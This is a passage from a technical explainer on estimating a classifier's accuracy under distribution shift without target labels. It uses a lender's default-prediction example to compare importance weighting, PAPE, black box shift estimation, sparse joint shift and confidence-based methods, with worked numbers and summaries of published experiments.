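Importance weighting does not detect changes in the link. If the repayment scheme from the previous section cuts the default rate among low-income applicants to 20% while their share rises to 70%, true accuracy is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 41%, but the weighted estimate is still 69%.

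### Thin and missing support

Weighting has a cost even when both conditions hold, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the average. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the lender's 100 source applicants, this is $100^2 / (40 \times 1.75^2 + 60 \times 0.5^2)$, or about 73. The change in the mix has reduced the lender's effective sample size by about a quarter.

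A larger change can shrink the effective sample to a small fraction of the real one. If 5% of source applicants had low incomes and 70% of target applicants do, each low-income source applicant counts 14 times, and the effective sample is about 10% of the real one. Out of 1,000 labelled applicants, the 50 with low incomes would determine 70% of the estimate.

The weights can also have no upper limit, a case that *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) studies. This happens, for example, when the source inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the target inputs follow a normal distribution with the same mean and a variance of 2. Every value that can occur in the target can also occur in the source, so the support condition holds. But the average squared weight is infinite, and a single extreme case can swing the estimate however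 large the sample is.

When analysts fit models with weights, one compromise they use is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* describes the choice of power as a trade-off between correcting the shift and inflating the variance. If the lender replaced its weights of 1.75 and 0.5 with their square roots, its effective sample would rise from 73% to 91% of the actual sample. But its accuracy estimate would be 73%, about halfway from the fully weighted estimate back to the old accuracy of 78%.

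If the support condition fails outright, no choice of weights can correct the estimate. Suppose the lender left students out of its trial and they now make up 10% of applicants. The other 90% are split 70 to 30 between low and high incomes. The model's accuracy is 69% on that 90% and unknown on students. Overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 62.1%, if the model is wrong about every student, to 72.1%, if it is right about all of them.

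The weighting formula still produces a single estimate, but its value depends on whether the software rescales the weights, and no evidence supports either choice. Without rescaling, the weights sum to 90 for every 100 source applicants and the estimate is 62.1%, as if the model were wrong about every student. Many programs rescale the weights to average 1, which gives 69%, as if the model were as accurate for students as for everyone else.

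Chen and Xia (2026) argue in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that concept shift is ill-defined when some target inputs never occur in the source distribution. Researchers usually measure concept shift by averaging the gap between $P_S(Y \mid x)$ and $P_T(Y \mid x)$ over the inputs. But a distribution determines conditional probabilities only for inputs that occur in it. The source data contain no students, so any default rate for students is compatible with $P_S$. Whether the default rate among students has changed is therefore undefined, and the average gap over target applicants depends on which source rate one chooses for them.

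The model has a definite accuracy on students, which their labels would reveal. The argument is therefore a problem for theories that split a loss of accuracy into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to concept shift. For monitoring, it means that assuming a fixed link gives no information about inputs outside the source data. A lender that wants to estimate accuracy on students needs a further assumption, for instance that they default at the same rate as other people with low incomes.

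Chen and Xia propose a replacement based on optimal transport, which matches each source input with target inputs so that the total distance is as small as possible. Their measure compares the label distributions within each matched pair, so it is defined even when the two sets of inputs do not overlap. However, it can be above zero even when the link between inputs and labels has not changed. When the lender's low-income share rises to 70%, the matching has to pair 30 of every 100 source applicants, all with high incomes, with low-income target applicants. Default rates in those pairs differ by 50 percentage points, so the measure equals 0.15 (leaving aside a small smoothing term), although no group's default rate has changed. Estimating the measure also requires labels from the target data, so it cannot be used to monitor a model without them.

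### Averaging the model's confidence

Steingrimsson and colleagues also give an equivalent formula that needs no weights. The analyst estimates from the source data how often the model is right for each kind of input, then averages those rates over the target inputs. For the lender, this gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9, again 69%.

Many classifiers already output something like these rates, in the form of a confidence for each prediction. If the confidences are calibrated on the target data, a fraction $c$ of the cases with confidence $c$ are predicted correctly, and therefore

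$$A_T = \sum_c P_T(\text{confidence}=c)\times c$$

which is the mean confidence. Suppose the lender's model reports a confidence of 0.6 for low-income applicants and 0.9 for high-income ones. Its mean confidence falls from 0.78 to 0.69 as the mix changes, and the lender can calculate this without source labels or weights.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, derive confidence intervals for this estimate. If outcomes are independent, the number of correct predictions is a sum of coin flips, each with its own probability, and such a sum has a known distribution. For 1,000 target applicants, the lender's 95% interval would run from about 66% to 72%. The interval accounts only for chance in the outcomes, so it is centred on the wrong number if the confidences are wrong. In their tests on synthetic data under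 covariate shift, the average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, but which estimator did best depended heavily on the case.

Calibrated scores can also estimate other measures of performance. One is F1, which ignores correctly predicted negatives and is therefore popular when positives are rare:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Of every 100 target applicants, the model flags 70 as defaulters, and their scores imply 42 true positives and 28 false positives. The other 30 should include 3 defaulters, who are the false negatives. F1 is therefore about 0.73, up from 0.69 in the source data. But accuracy has fallen by nine points, so whether a shift is harmful can depend on the measure.

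### Why calibration on source data is not enough

A confidence of 0.6 may be right on average for a mixed group of borrowers but not for every subgroup within it. If the proportions of the subgroups change, calibration fails, even though each subgroup's default rate is the same as before.

Suppose the lender also records whether applicants own their homes, but its model doesn't use this information. Among low-income applicants, 80% of renters and 40% of owners default. The source data contain equal numbers of low-income renters and owners, so 60% of low-income applicants default and the model's confidence of 0.6 is calibrated. In the target data, three-quarters of low-income applicants are owners.

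| Per 1,000 applicants | Source | Target | Weight | Default rate | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, renting | 200 | 175 | 0.875 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Low income, owning | 200 | 525 | 2.625 | 40% | 0.6 |
| High income | 600 | 300 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.9 |

This is a covariate shift because income and ownership are both recorded and the default rate for each combination of the two is unchanged. Among low-income target applicants, 50% now default (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40%), so the model is right about half of them. Its true accuracy is 62%, but its mean confidence is still 69%.

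Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, designed Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE) to correct this. PAPE combines importance weighting with calibrated confidence:

1. Train a classifier to separate source inputs from target inputs, and compute the weights $w(x)$ from it.
2. Take the deployed model's scores on labelled source cases, and fit a function $c$ that predicts the true label from the score. Each case counts in proportion to its weight.
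3. Apply $c$ to the model's scores on the target data.
4. Estimate accuracy, F1 or another measure from the recalibrated scores.

In the lender's case, step 2 uses the source applicants with a confidence of 0.6. The 200 renters count 0.875 times each and the 200 owners 2.625 times each, so the weighted default rate is 50%. PAPE replaces 0.6 with 0.5 and keeps 0.9, without changing the deployed model's predictions. It then estimates accuracy at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 62%, which is correct.

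Białek and colleagues prove that PAPE's error in estimating accuracy is at most the average calibration error that remains on the target data after recalibration. The same bound holds for any other measure that averages a value between 0 and 1 over the cases. The estimate is therefore close if the recalibrated scores are nearly right, but concluding that they are still requires good weights and an unchanged link.

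### The census experiments

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on American census data. For each of the 50 states, they trained five kinds of model on 2015 data for five prediction tasks, including income, employment and travel time to work. They used the 2016 data as labelled source data for the estimators and the 2017 and 2018 data, split into chunks of 2,000 people, as target data. After dropping cases with too little data or a model worse than chance, they were left with 959 pairs of dataset and model and 36,557 chunks.

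They divided each error by the standard error of the measure for a chunk of that size, which is about 0.9 percentage points for an accuracy of 80%. On this scale, even if the model's underlying accuracy never changed, chance variation would produce a mean absolute error of about 0.8 in a chunk's measured accuracy. The table gives the mean absolute errors. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

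| Method | How it estimates performance | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Repeats the 2016 result | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Reverse testing, modified | Trains a model on the deployed model's predictions and tests it on source data | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Confidence optimal transport | Distance between target scores and source labels | 2.10 | – | – |
| Average thresholded confidence | Share of cases above a confidence threshold | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
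| Difference of confidence | Regression on the change in mean confidence | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Calibrated confidence | Calibration on source data, unweighted | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | Weighted source performance | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | Weighted calibration | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

PAPE had the lowest error on all three measures, and its lead was larger when performance had changed a lot. But most of its improvement over repeating the 2016 result came from steps it shares with older methods. For a model with 80% accuracy, an error of 1.62 is about 1.4 percentage points, and importance weighting and PAPE both reduce that to about 0.9. The paper reports a p-value of zero for PAPE's lead over the next-best method. This overstates the evidence because five models share each dataset, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

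The paper does not measure whether the link between inputs and labels changed between 2016 and 2018, but its results give indirect evidence. PAPE cannot correct for concept shift, so a large change in accuracy from that cause would have produced a large error. The average error is close to what chance alone would produce, so such changes must usually have been small. Small changes are unsurprising in the same state one or two years later, which makes the census data a favourable test. The results give no reason to expect a small error after a recession or a change in the law.

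A second experiment used eight datasets from TableShift, a collection built around differences between two populations, such as people in different geographic regions. Białek and colleagues say that these shifts need not be pure covariate shifts. PAPE again came first, but its accuracy error was 1.52, compared with 2.11 for no adjustment. This test was also easier than real monitoring because the labelled data used to fit the estimators included cases from the shifted population, and a deployed monitor would have no labels for such cases.

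Białek and colleagues state that PAPE will not work under concept shift, that it cannot recalibrate for inputs outside the source data, and that it works best with few features, because the weights are harder to estimate with more. In a smaller test on Californian employment data, every method did worse on smaller chunks, and importance weighting declined most. Three of the four authors work for NannyML, which makes software for monitoring models without labels. Silicon Canals reports that the data-quality company Soda has bought NannyML. NannyML repeats the warnings in its product documentation, where it calls the need for an unchanged link "a strong limitation".

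Other estimators rely on the same assumption and can give quite different results from the same data. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) tested a new estimator on linear models under covariate shifts that affected only a few features. It reports a detection power of 0.848 for its own method and about 0.14 for competing methods, which performed worst when the model's performance had changed a lot. A monitor can therefore miss a loss of accuracy even when the link is fixed, because its estimation method is poor.

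### When the link moves a little

An exactly unchanged link is unlikely, so it matters how fast the estimate gets worse as the assumption fails. Let $\hat{A}$ be the importance-weighted accuracy, with perfect weights and unlimited data. Its error is

$$|A_T-\hat{A}| = \Bigl|\sum_x P_T(x)\bigl[P_T(Y=f(x)\mid x)-P_S(Y=f(x)\mid x)\bigr]\Bigr| \le \sum_x P_T(x)\,\bigl|P_T(Y=f(x)\mid x)-P_S(Y=f(x)\mid x)\bigr|$$

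The right-hand side is the average change, over target inputs, in the chance that the model is right. If that average is at most $d$, the estimate is off by at most $d$. If $d$ is 5 points, the lender's accuracy is between 64% and 74%. It falls to 64% if the model becomes 5 points less accurate for all applicants, or about 7 points less accurate for low-income applicants alone. If the model gets worse for one group and better for the other, the changes partly cancel and the error is smaller.

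The interval is most useful for working out how much the link could change before accuracy falls too low. If the lender needs an accuracy of at least 65%, its estimate of 69% leaves room for an average change of 4 points. Someone who knows the loan market can then judge whether a change that large is plausible, which is easier than judging whether the link is exactly fixed.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper about language models that stand in for consumer panels, recommends a similar check. The check caps the change for any single kind of input at a value $\Gamma$, computes the best and worst estimates within that cap, and finds the smallest $\Gamma$ that would reverse the conclusion. The paper also suggests basing the largest plausible $\Gamma$ on the size of the covariate shift, citing a finding by Jin and colleagues that concept shift is typically no larger. That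 rule might be reasonable where the finding holds, but it is dangerous for a monitor because the covariate shift is zero under pure concept shift, so the rule would set the cap at zero when the estimate is wrong.

Steingrimsson and colleagues limit the shape of the change as well as its size. For a yes-or-no outcome, their model multiplies the odds of the outcome by the same factor $e^{\eta}$ for every input:

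$$\frac{P_T(Y=1\mid x)}{P_T(Y=0\mid x)} = e^{\eta}\,\frac{P_S(Y=1\mid x)}{P_S(Y=0\mid x)}$$

When $\eta$ is zero, the link is unchanged. The analyst cannot determine $\eta$ from the target inputs, so they compute the model's performance for a range of values. If the odds of default might have halved or doubled, the lender's accuracy lies between 58% and 77%.

They suggest narrowing the range with outside knowledge of how common the outcome is in the target population. If the link were unchanged, 45% of the lender's target applicants would default. If an economist is confident that the true figure is between 40% and 50%, accuracy must lie between 65% and 72%. This interval is narrow mainly because the method assumes that everyone's odds change by the same factor. If low-income applicants became safer and high-income applicants riskier, the overall default rate could stay at 45% while accuracy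 fell below 65%.

### Unrecorded variables

As the repayment scheme in the previous section showed, whether the link is fixed depends on which variables the lender has recorded. In general, let $u$ be a variable that affects the outcome but is missing from the data. Then

$$P(Y \mid x) = \sum_u P(Y \mid x,u)\,P(u \mid x)$$

Even if $P(Y \mid x,u)$ never changes, $P(Y \mid x)$ changes when $P(u \mid x)$ does.

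In the home ownership example, importance weighting and PAPE both give the correct 62% if the lender records ownership. If it records only income, the weights are 1.75 and 0.5 again, and both methods give 69%.

This is probably a common way for the assumption to fail, because no dataset contains everything that affects an outcome. Researchers face the same problem when they apply medical trial results to new populations. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) notes that their equivalent assumption will often not hold exactly, because the data lack some of the variables that alter a treatment's effect.

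The obvious remedy is to record more variables, which need not be inputs to the deployed model. But each added variable is another way the source and target data can differ. Adding home ownership lowers the lender's effective sample size from 73% to 59% of the actual size. With enough variables, some target applicants will have no counterpart in the source data.

That drawback is worth accepting for home ownership, which matters to the outcome, but weighting on some variables adds error without correcting anything. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) calculates this effect for models fitted with weights, in an example where the source inputs are spread evenly. Each feature that shifts but has no bearing on the outcome multiplies the leading term of the error by $1+\tau^2/3$, where $\tau$ is the size of the shift. With $\tau = 1$, one such feature increases the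 term by a third, and ten multiply it by almost 18. The paper proposes learning from labelled source data which combinations of features matter, and computing weights from those alone.

The lender could similarly check in its source data whether the model's accuracy varies with a feature when the other features are held fixed. If accuracy doesn't vary, the lender can leave that feature out when computing the weights. The check relies on source labels, so it can miss a feature that began to affect accuracy only after deployment.

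Adding a variable can also introduce concept shift if the variable's meaning changes, as it did for the count of credit enquiries in the case from du Pisanie and colleagues. A lender that weighted on that count would apply out-of-date default rates. Leaving the count out would have avoided that error but would also have missed any real change in how often people apply for credit.

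## Label shift: a rival assumption that fits the same data

The lender could instead assume label shift, in which the share of defaulters changes but defaulters and repayers each keep the same mix of incomes. The lender can also estimate accuracy from new inputs under this assumption, but the estimate can be very different from the one that assumes a fixed link, even for the same applicants.

Label shift is a natural assumption when the label causes the input. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) gives the example of a dengue outbreak. More patients have dengue, but the disease produces the same symptoms. A patient with those symptoms is therefore more likely to have dengue than before the outbreak.

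### Recovering the class frequencies

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* introduces black box shift estimation, a method for estimating the new class frequencies from a model's predictions. The first step is to measure how often the model predicts each label within each true class. In the lender's source data, the model predicts default for 24 of the 30 defaulters (80%) and for 16 of the 70 repayers (22.9%). Under label shift, both rates stay the same because a prediction depends only on the input, and the inputs within each class keep the same distribution.

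Suppose again that 70% of target applicants have low incomes, so the model predicts default for 70% of them. If $q$ is the unknown share of defaulters, then

$$0.8\,q + 0.229\,(1-q) = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{0.7-0.229}{0.8-0.229} = 0.825$$

The estimated default rate is 82.5%, up from 30% in the source data.

With more than two classes there is one such equation for each label the model can predict. Let $C$ be the matrix whose entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is $P_S(f(X)=j \mid Y=i)$, let $\tilde q$ list the shares of target cases with each prediction, and let $q$ list the unknown class frequencies. Then $\tilde q = Cq$, and so

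$$q = C^{-1}\tilde q$$

The method requires $C$ to be invertible. For two classes, this means the model must predict default at different rates for defaulters and repayers. The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated as long as these rates differ. A model that predicted repayment for everybody would fail, because its predictions would be the same whatever the default rate. Every class in the target data must also occur in the source data.

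A model that barely separates the classes gives an imprecise estimate. The lender divides by 0.571, the difference between its two prediction rates, so an error of 1 percentage point in the measured share of low-income applicants becomes an error of 1.75 points in the default rate. If the two rates differed by only 10 points, the same error would become 10 points. When the model never predicts some rare class, the paper suggests using its predicted probabilities instead of its predicted labels, or merging classes.

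The paper tested the method on two image collections, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, after resampling them to change the class frequencies. On the digits, the method estimated the changes better than kernel mean matching, an older method whose software could not handle more than about 8,000 cases. Resampling by class guarantees label shift, so these results are evidence that the estimator works when the label shift assumption holds, but not that the assumption holds in practice.

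### From class frequencies to accuracy

Once the lender has the class frequencies, it can weight each labelled source case by the ratio of its class's frequency in the new data to that in the source data. Defaulters get a weight of 0.825/0.3 = 2.75 and repayers get 0.175/0.7 = 0.25.

| Per 100 source applicants | Correct | Wrong | Weight | Weighted correct | Weighted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
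| Defaulters (30) | 24 | 6 | 2.75 | 66 | 16.5 |
| Repayers (70) | 54 | 16 | 0.25 | 13.5 | 4 |

The estimated accuracy under label shift is 79.5%. Weighting the same source cases by income, assuming a fixed link, gave 69%. Source accuracy was 78%, so the first assumption would lead the lender to conclude that its model has become slightly better, and the second that it has become much worse.

| 70% of applicants have low incomes | Covariate shift | Label shift |
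|---|---|---|
| Default rate, all applicants | 45% | 82.5% |
| Default rate, low income | 60% | 94% |
| Default rate, high income | 10% | 55% |
| Model's accuracy | 69% | 79.5% |

Under label shift, this model's accuracy could hardly have changed. The model correctly classifies 80% of defaulters and 77.1% of repayers, so its accuracy on any mixture of the two is between 77.1% and 80%. A lender that assumes label shift therefore rules out a serious loss of accuracy before looking at any new applicants.

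### Why no estimator works under both assumptions

The table above illustrates Garg and colleagues' corollary that no estimator can be right under every kind of shift. Both columns use the same source data and target inputs, so an estimator must produce the same estimate for both, but the correct values are 10.5 points apart.

One example uses a single numerical input and two classes. Within each class, the input follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the two classes have different means. The first class makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the source data, and the target inputs are drawn from the same two normal distributions mixed in proportions $\beta$ and $1-\beta$. Those target inputs could have come from a change in class frequencies or from a covariate shift that happened to make the inputs typical of one class more common.

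Garg and colleagues conclude that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because the last line of their derivation has a sign error. With the sign corrected, the difference between the error under covariate shift, $E_1$, and the error under label shift, $E_2$, is

$$E_1 - E_2 = (\alpha-\beta)\left[\int_{f=1}\frac{\phi_0\,\phi_1}{p_S}\,dx - \int_{f=0}\frac{\phi_0\,\phi_1}{p_S}\,dx\right]$$

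where $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the densities of the input in the two classes and $p_S$ is its density in the source data. The integrals measure how much the classes overlap in the region where the classifier predicts 1 and in the region where it predicts 0. If the overlap is equal in the two regions, the assumptions agree. This happens, for instance, when the source classes are equally common and the classifier draws its boundary halfway between the two means. The corollary still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the answers differ, and the lender's model is one.

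The choice of assumption matters little when the classes barely overlap, because both integrals in the formula are then close to zero. For example, a clear image of a handwritten 7 is a 7 however common sevens become, so the two assumptions give nearly the same accuracy for a digit classifier. The choice can matter more when predicting repayment from income, because income leaves repayment much more uncertain.

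In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) tested six methods for estimating class frequencies on several simulated kinds of shift other than label shift. They note that researchers had previously tested such methods almost entirely under label shift. Many methods that work well under label shift did not work well under the other kinds, and none worked well under every kind.

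Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that calibrating a model on new data, estimating the new class frequencies and predicting the model's accuracy are equivalent, in the sense that a perfect solution to any one would solve the other two. Restating one of these tasks as another therefore does not avoid the problem either.

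### A change in the link that needs no new labels

In the example, label shift raises the default rate among low-income applicants from 60% to 94%, so the link between inputs and labels changes too. For two classes, the new rate for an input $x$ is

$$P_T(Y=1\mid x) = \frac{w_1\,P_S(Y=1\mid x)}{w_1\,P_S(Y=1\mid x) + w_0\,P_S(Y=0\mid x)}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the class weights, here 2.75 and 0.25. The formula leaves a probability of 0 or 1 unchanged and, if the class frequencies have changed, moves every probability in between.

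If label shift holds, the lender can therefore calculate a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ without any target labels. The common claim that nobody can detect concept shift without labels is strictly true only of pure concept shift, where the distribution of the inputs stays the same. When that distribution changes too, an assumption can relate its change to the change in $P(Y \mid X)$. Label shift, like covariate shift, leaves only one possible $P_T(Y \mid X)$, so the lender can estimate accuracy without assuming that $P(Y \mid X)$ is fixed.

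However, black box shift estimation relies on the assumption that when the link between inputs and labels changes, the inputs change too. In the earlier repayment scheme example, accuracy fell to 62% while the income mix stayed the same, so the method would still report 78%.

### Which assumption can unlabelled data refute?

Under label shift, the target input distribution must be a mixture of the source input distributions for each class. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) writes both the source and target input distributions this way, and adds that the class distributions must be linearly independent for the mixing proportions to be unique. For the lender, 80% of defaulters and 22.9% of repayers have low incomes, so any mixture of the two groups must have a low-income share between 22.9% and 80%. If the share in the target data falls outside that range by more than sampling error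 can explain, that rules out label shift.

If the share is 90%, black box shift estimation returns a default rate of 117.5% and a repayment rate of −17.5%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* sets negative weights to zero when it retrains a model, because a rare class can get a slightly negative estimate by chance. But a monitor that did this automatically would discard clear evidence that the label shift assumption was false.

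With more kinds of input the restriction becomes much tighter. Evans and G'Sell show that, for two classes with source frequency $p$ and target frequency $q$ of class 1, label shift implies

$$\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)} = \left(\frac{q}{p}-\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)P_S(Y=1\mid x) + \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Under label shift, if we plot how much more common each kind of applicant has become against its source default rate, the points must lie on a straight line. A lender that records only income has just two points, which always lie on a line, so it can only check whether that line implies a possible default rate.

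The table compares the mix that label shift would produce at a default rate of 82.5% with the mix in the previous section's home ownership example.

| Kind of applicant | Source default rate | Source share | Share under label shift | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, renting | 80% | 20% | 45% | 17.5% |
| Low income, owning | 40% | 20% | 25% | 52.5% |
| High income | 10% | 60% | 30% | 30% |

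Both target mixes contain 70% low-income applicants, so a lender that looked only at income could not tell them apart. A lender that also recorded ownership could rule out label shift, which requires the ratios of target to source share to lie on a straight line when plotted against default rate. In the example, the ratios are 0.5, 2.625 and 0.875 in order of increasing default rate, and no straight line fits them. This check would have stopped the lender from reporting 79.5% accuracy when the true accuracy was 62%.

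For inputs too complex to tabulate, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* suggests weighting the source inputs by the estimated class weights and comparing them with the target inputs in a two-sample test. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* offers another check, in which the analyst splits both datasets by a feature such as age group, estimates the class frequencies within each part, and adds them up. If label shift holds, the total should match the estimate from the undivided data.

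Unlabelled data cannot refute covariate shift in this way. Tasche (*Factorizable joint shift revisited*, 2026) points out that if the target inputs lie within the support of the source data, meaning they contain no new kinds of applicant, we can always construct a joint distribution that has exactly those inputs and the old $P(Y \mid X)$. Since covariate shift fits any such inputs perfectly, the fit is not evidence that covariate shift has occurred.

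This asymmetry qualifies a remark in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that nobody can tell the two kinds of shift apart from the data alone. The remark is right when the inputs fit label shift, because they then fit covariate shift too. But some inputs fit only covariate shift, which rules out label shift. Even then, the lender can't conclude that the link is fixed, because many other kinds of shift would also fit those inputs.

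Passing the check is only weak support for label shift when there are few kinds of input. If there were hundreds and the ratios all lay close to one sloping line, label shift would be the more natural explanation, because a covariate shift could produce that pattern only by coincidence. A flat line, with every ratio equal to 1, doesn't support label shift, because a pure concept shift also leaves the inputs unchanged.

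Analysts often choose between the assumptions by asking whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* cites an argument by Schölkopf and colleagues that covariate shift suits predicting effects from causes, while label shift suits predicting causes from effects. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift suits diagnosis. A low income can cause a default, which favours covariate shift for the lender. According to the paper, neither assumption holds if an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the label. A recession would be such a variable if it both cut people's incomes and made repayment harder at every income.

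Outside information can help more. Label shift implies that 82.5% of all applicants would default, including 55% of those with high incomes. Someone who knows the loan market could probably reject that at once. A rough estimate of the overall default rate would be enough to decide between 45% and 82.5%.

### Allowing both kinds of shift

An analyst who cannot choose might prefer an assumption that includes both. Factorizable joint shift, which He and colleagues proposed in 2021, requires only that the change in frequency of each combination of input and label is a product of two factors:

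$$\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)} = u(x)\,v(y)$$

Factorizable joint shift reduces to covariate shift when $v$ is constant and to label shift when $u$ is constant. Tasche shows that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, and extends this result from classes to numerical outcomes.

For two classes, the definition means that the odds of default change by the same factor for every kind of applicant. Steingrimsson and colleagues use this model in their sensitivity analysis. The factor is 1 under covariate shift and, for the lender's data, 2.75/0.25 = 11 under label shift. Every positive factor fits the target inputs exactly, so they can't be used to choose between these two values.

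| Odds of default multiplied by | Default rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 58% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 45% | 69% |
| 2 | 58% | 77% |
| 11 (label shift) | 82.5% | 79.5% |

The default rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and accuracy anywhere from 30% to about 81%. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* finds the assumption unsuitable for estimating class frequencies unless the analyst adds further constraints. By using it, the lender avoids choosing between two more specific assumptions but can no longer get a single estimate of the default rate or accuracy.

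### Sparse joint shift

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a narrower assumption that does allow an estimate. Under sparse joint shift, the label and a few features can change together in any way, but the remaining features keep the same distribution once we know the label and those few features. If $I$ is the set of features that shift, and $I^c$ is the rest, then

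$$P_S(X_{I^c} \mid X_I, Y) = P_T(X_{I^c} \mid X_I, Y)$$

Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. The share who leave rises in some states and falls in others, but within each state, the customers who leave have the same characteristics as before, and so do those who stay. The analyst does not need to know in advance that state is the feature that shifted, only that at most $m$ features did. With $m = 0$, the assumption is ordinary label shift.

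If the analyst does know the feature, they can estimate label shift separately within each group it defines. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) describes this as a conditional version of the confusion matrix method. For each state, the company would measure how often its model flags customers who leave and how often it flags customers who stay, then solve for the new share of leavers. It would then combine the results across states.

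Chen and colleagues prove that the target distribution is identifiable if the features that did not shift distinguish the classes well enough. Formally, for every rival to the true set of shifted features that has at most $m$ features, the following must hold: when the values of all features in either set are fixed, the distributions of the remaining features in the different classes are linearly independent. If half or more of the features may shift, the true set and a rival set can together include every feature, so none remain to distinguish the classes. The condition therefore fails for a lender that records only income and home ownership if even one of them may shift.

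The SEES software searches for weights that depend on the label and at most a few features, and that make the weighted source inputs resemble the target inputs. It then applies these weights to the model's errors on source data. The SEES-c version handles continuous features, while SEES-d handles discrete ones by trying each possible set of shifted features.

Chen and colleagues used COVID-19 test records to simulate a variant that was more harmful to older people. The source and target data each contained 5,000 younger and 5,000 older people. The positive rate was 40% for both groups in the source data, but in the target data it was 50% for younger people and 80% for older people. The true accuracy gap between source and target was 15.5 points. SEES-d estimated it at 16.7, black box shift estimation at 26.3, and KLIEP, a method that weights cases by their inputs, at 1.58.

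SEES-d also identified age as the feature that had shifted jointly with the label. A monitor that tracked one feature at a time would have missed this, because age had the same distribution in both datasets while most other features had changed. But the simulation satisfied the sparse joint shift assumption exactly, which favours SEES over methods that make other assumptions.

The more informative test used real differences between populations rather than simulated shifts. Chen and colleagues trained models on data from one state or year and estimated their accuracy on data from another. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimated accuracy gap, in percentage points, for a gradient boosting model (a combination of many small decision trees).

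| Dataset | Difference | SEES-c | SEES-d | Black box shift estimation | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | States | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | States | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | Years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES-c had the lowest error on all three datasets. SEES-d was slightly worse than black box shift estimation on the insurance data, although the paper describes SEES as consistently better than both older methods. On that dataset, SEES-c improved on KLIEP by 66%, the largest improvement reported, and on black box shift estimation by 19%. The paper doesn't compare SEES with the simplest baseline, which is to assume that accuracy has not changed.

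SEES is more flexible than black box shift estimation, but it did slightly worse under pure label shift, and its error tended to grow as more features shifted together with the label.

The workshop paper *Is Unsupervised Performance Estimation Impossible When Both Covariates and Labels shift?* concludes that such estimation is possible, which is correct if sparse joint shift holds. But sparse joint shift does not cover every case of covariate shift. Tasche proves that for any choice of shifted features, some covariate shifts violate this assumption, unless those features contain all the information that the inputs carry about the label. When they do, the identifiability condition fails.

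Tasche mainly criticizes how SEES chooses the shifted features. SEES selects the set that best reproduces the target inputs, but a better fit doesn't show that a set is the right one, since plain covariate shift would fit exactly. Any shift that is sparse in one set of features is also sparse in every larger set, so adding features never worsens the best possible fit, but it makes the answer harder to identify. Tasche also notes that SEES-d measures the fit of different sets on different combinations of features, so their scores may not be comparable. Chen and colleagues prove that SEES-d finds the right set with enough data, but their proof assumes exact sparse joint shift and some other conditions.

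*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* calls finding the shifted features an open problem when theory does not supply them. As an example where theory does, the paper describes an infection test whose error rates differ between two populations but plausibly stay the same among people of the same age group and sex. A doctor could then use knowledge of the disease to justify the choice of features, without relying on how well the weighted inputs fit.

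## Estimates from model confidence and from agreement between models

Covariate shift, label shift and sparse joint shift are assumptions about how the data change. Another family of methods relies on an assumption about how models behave, for example that a model's confidence falls when its accuracy falls. Researchers developed most of these methods for neural networks that classify images. A network trained on clear photographs may later receive foggy ones. If the source data contain no foggy photographs, the support condition fails and importance weighting can't help.

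### Counting low-confidence cases

Mean confidence is often a poor estimate of a neural network's accuracy. Such networks are usually overconfident, and recalibrating them on source data does not generally make them calibrated on new kinds of input. Garg and colleagues therefore proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses only whether each confidence is above or below a threshold:

1. Compute the model's confidence $s(x)$ for each held-out source case.
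2. Choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of source cases below it equals the model's source error.
3. Report the share of target cases below $t$ as the estimated target error.

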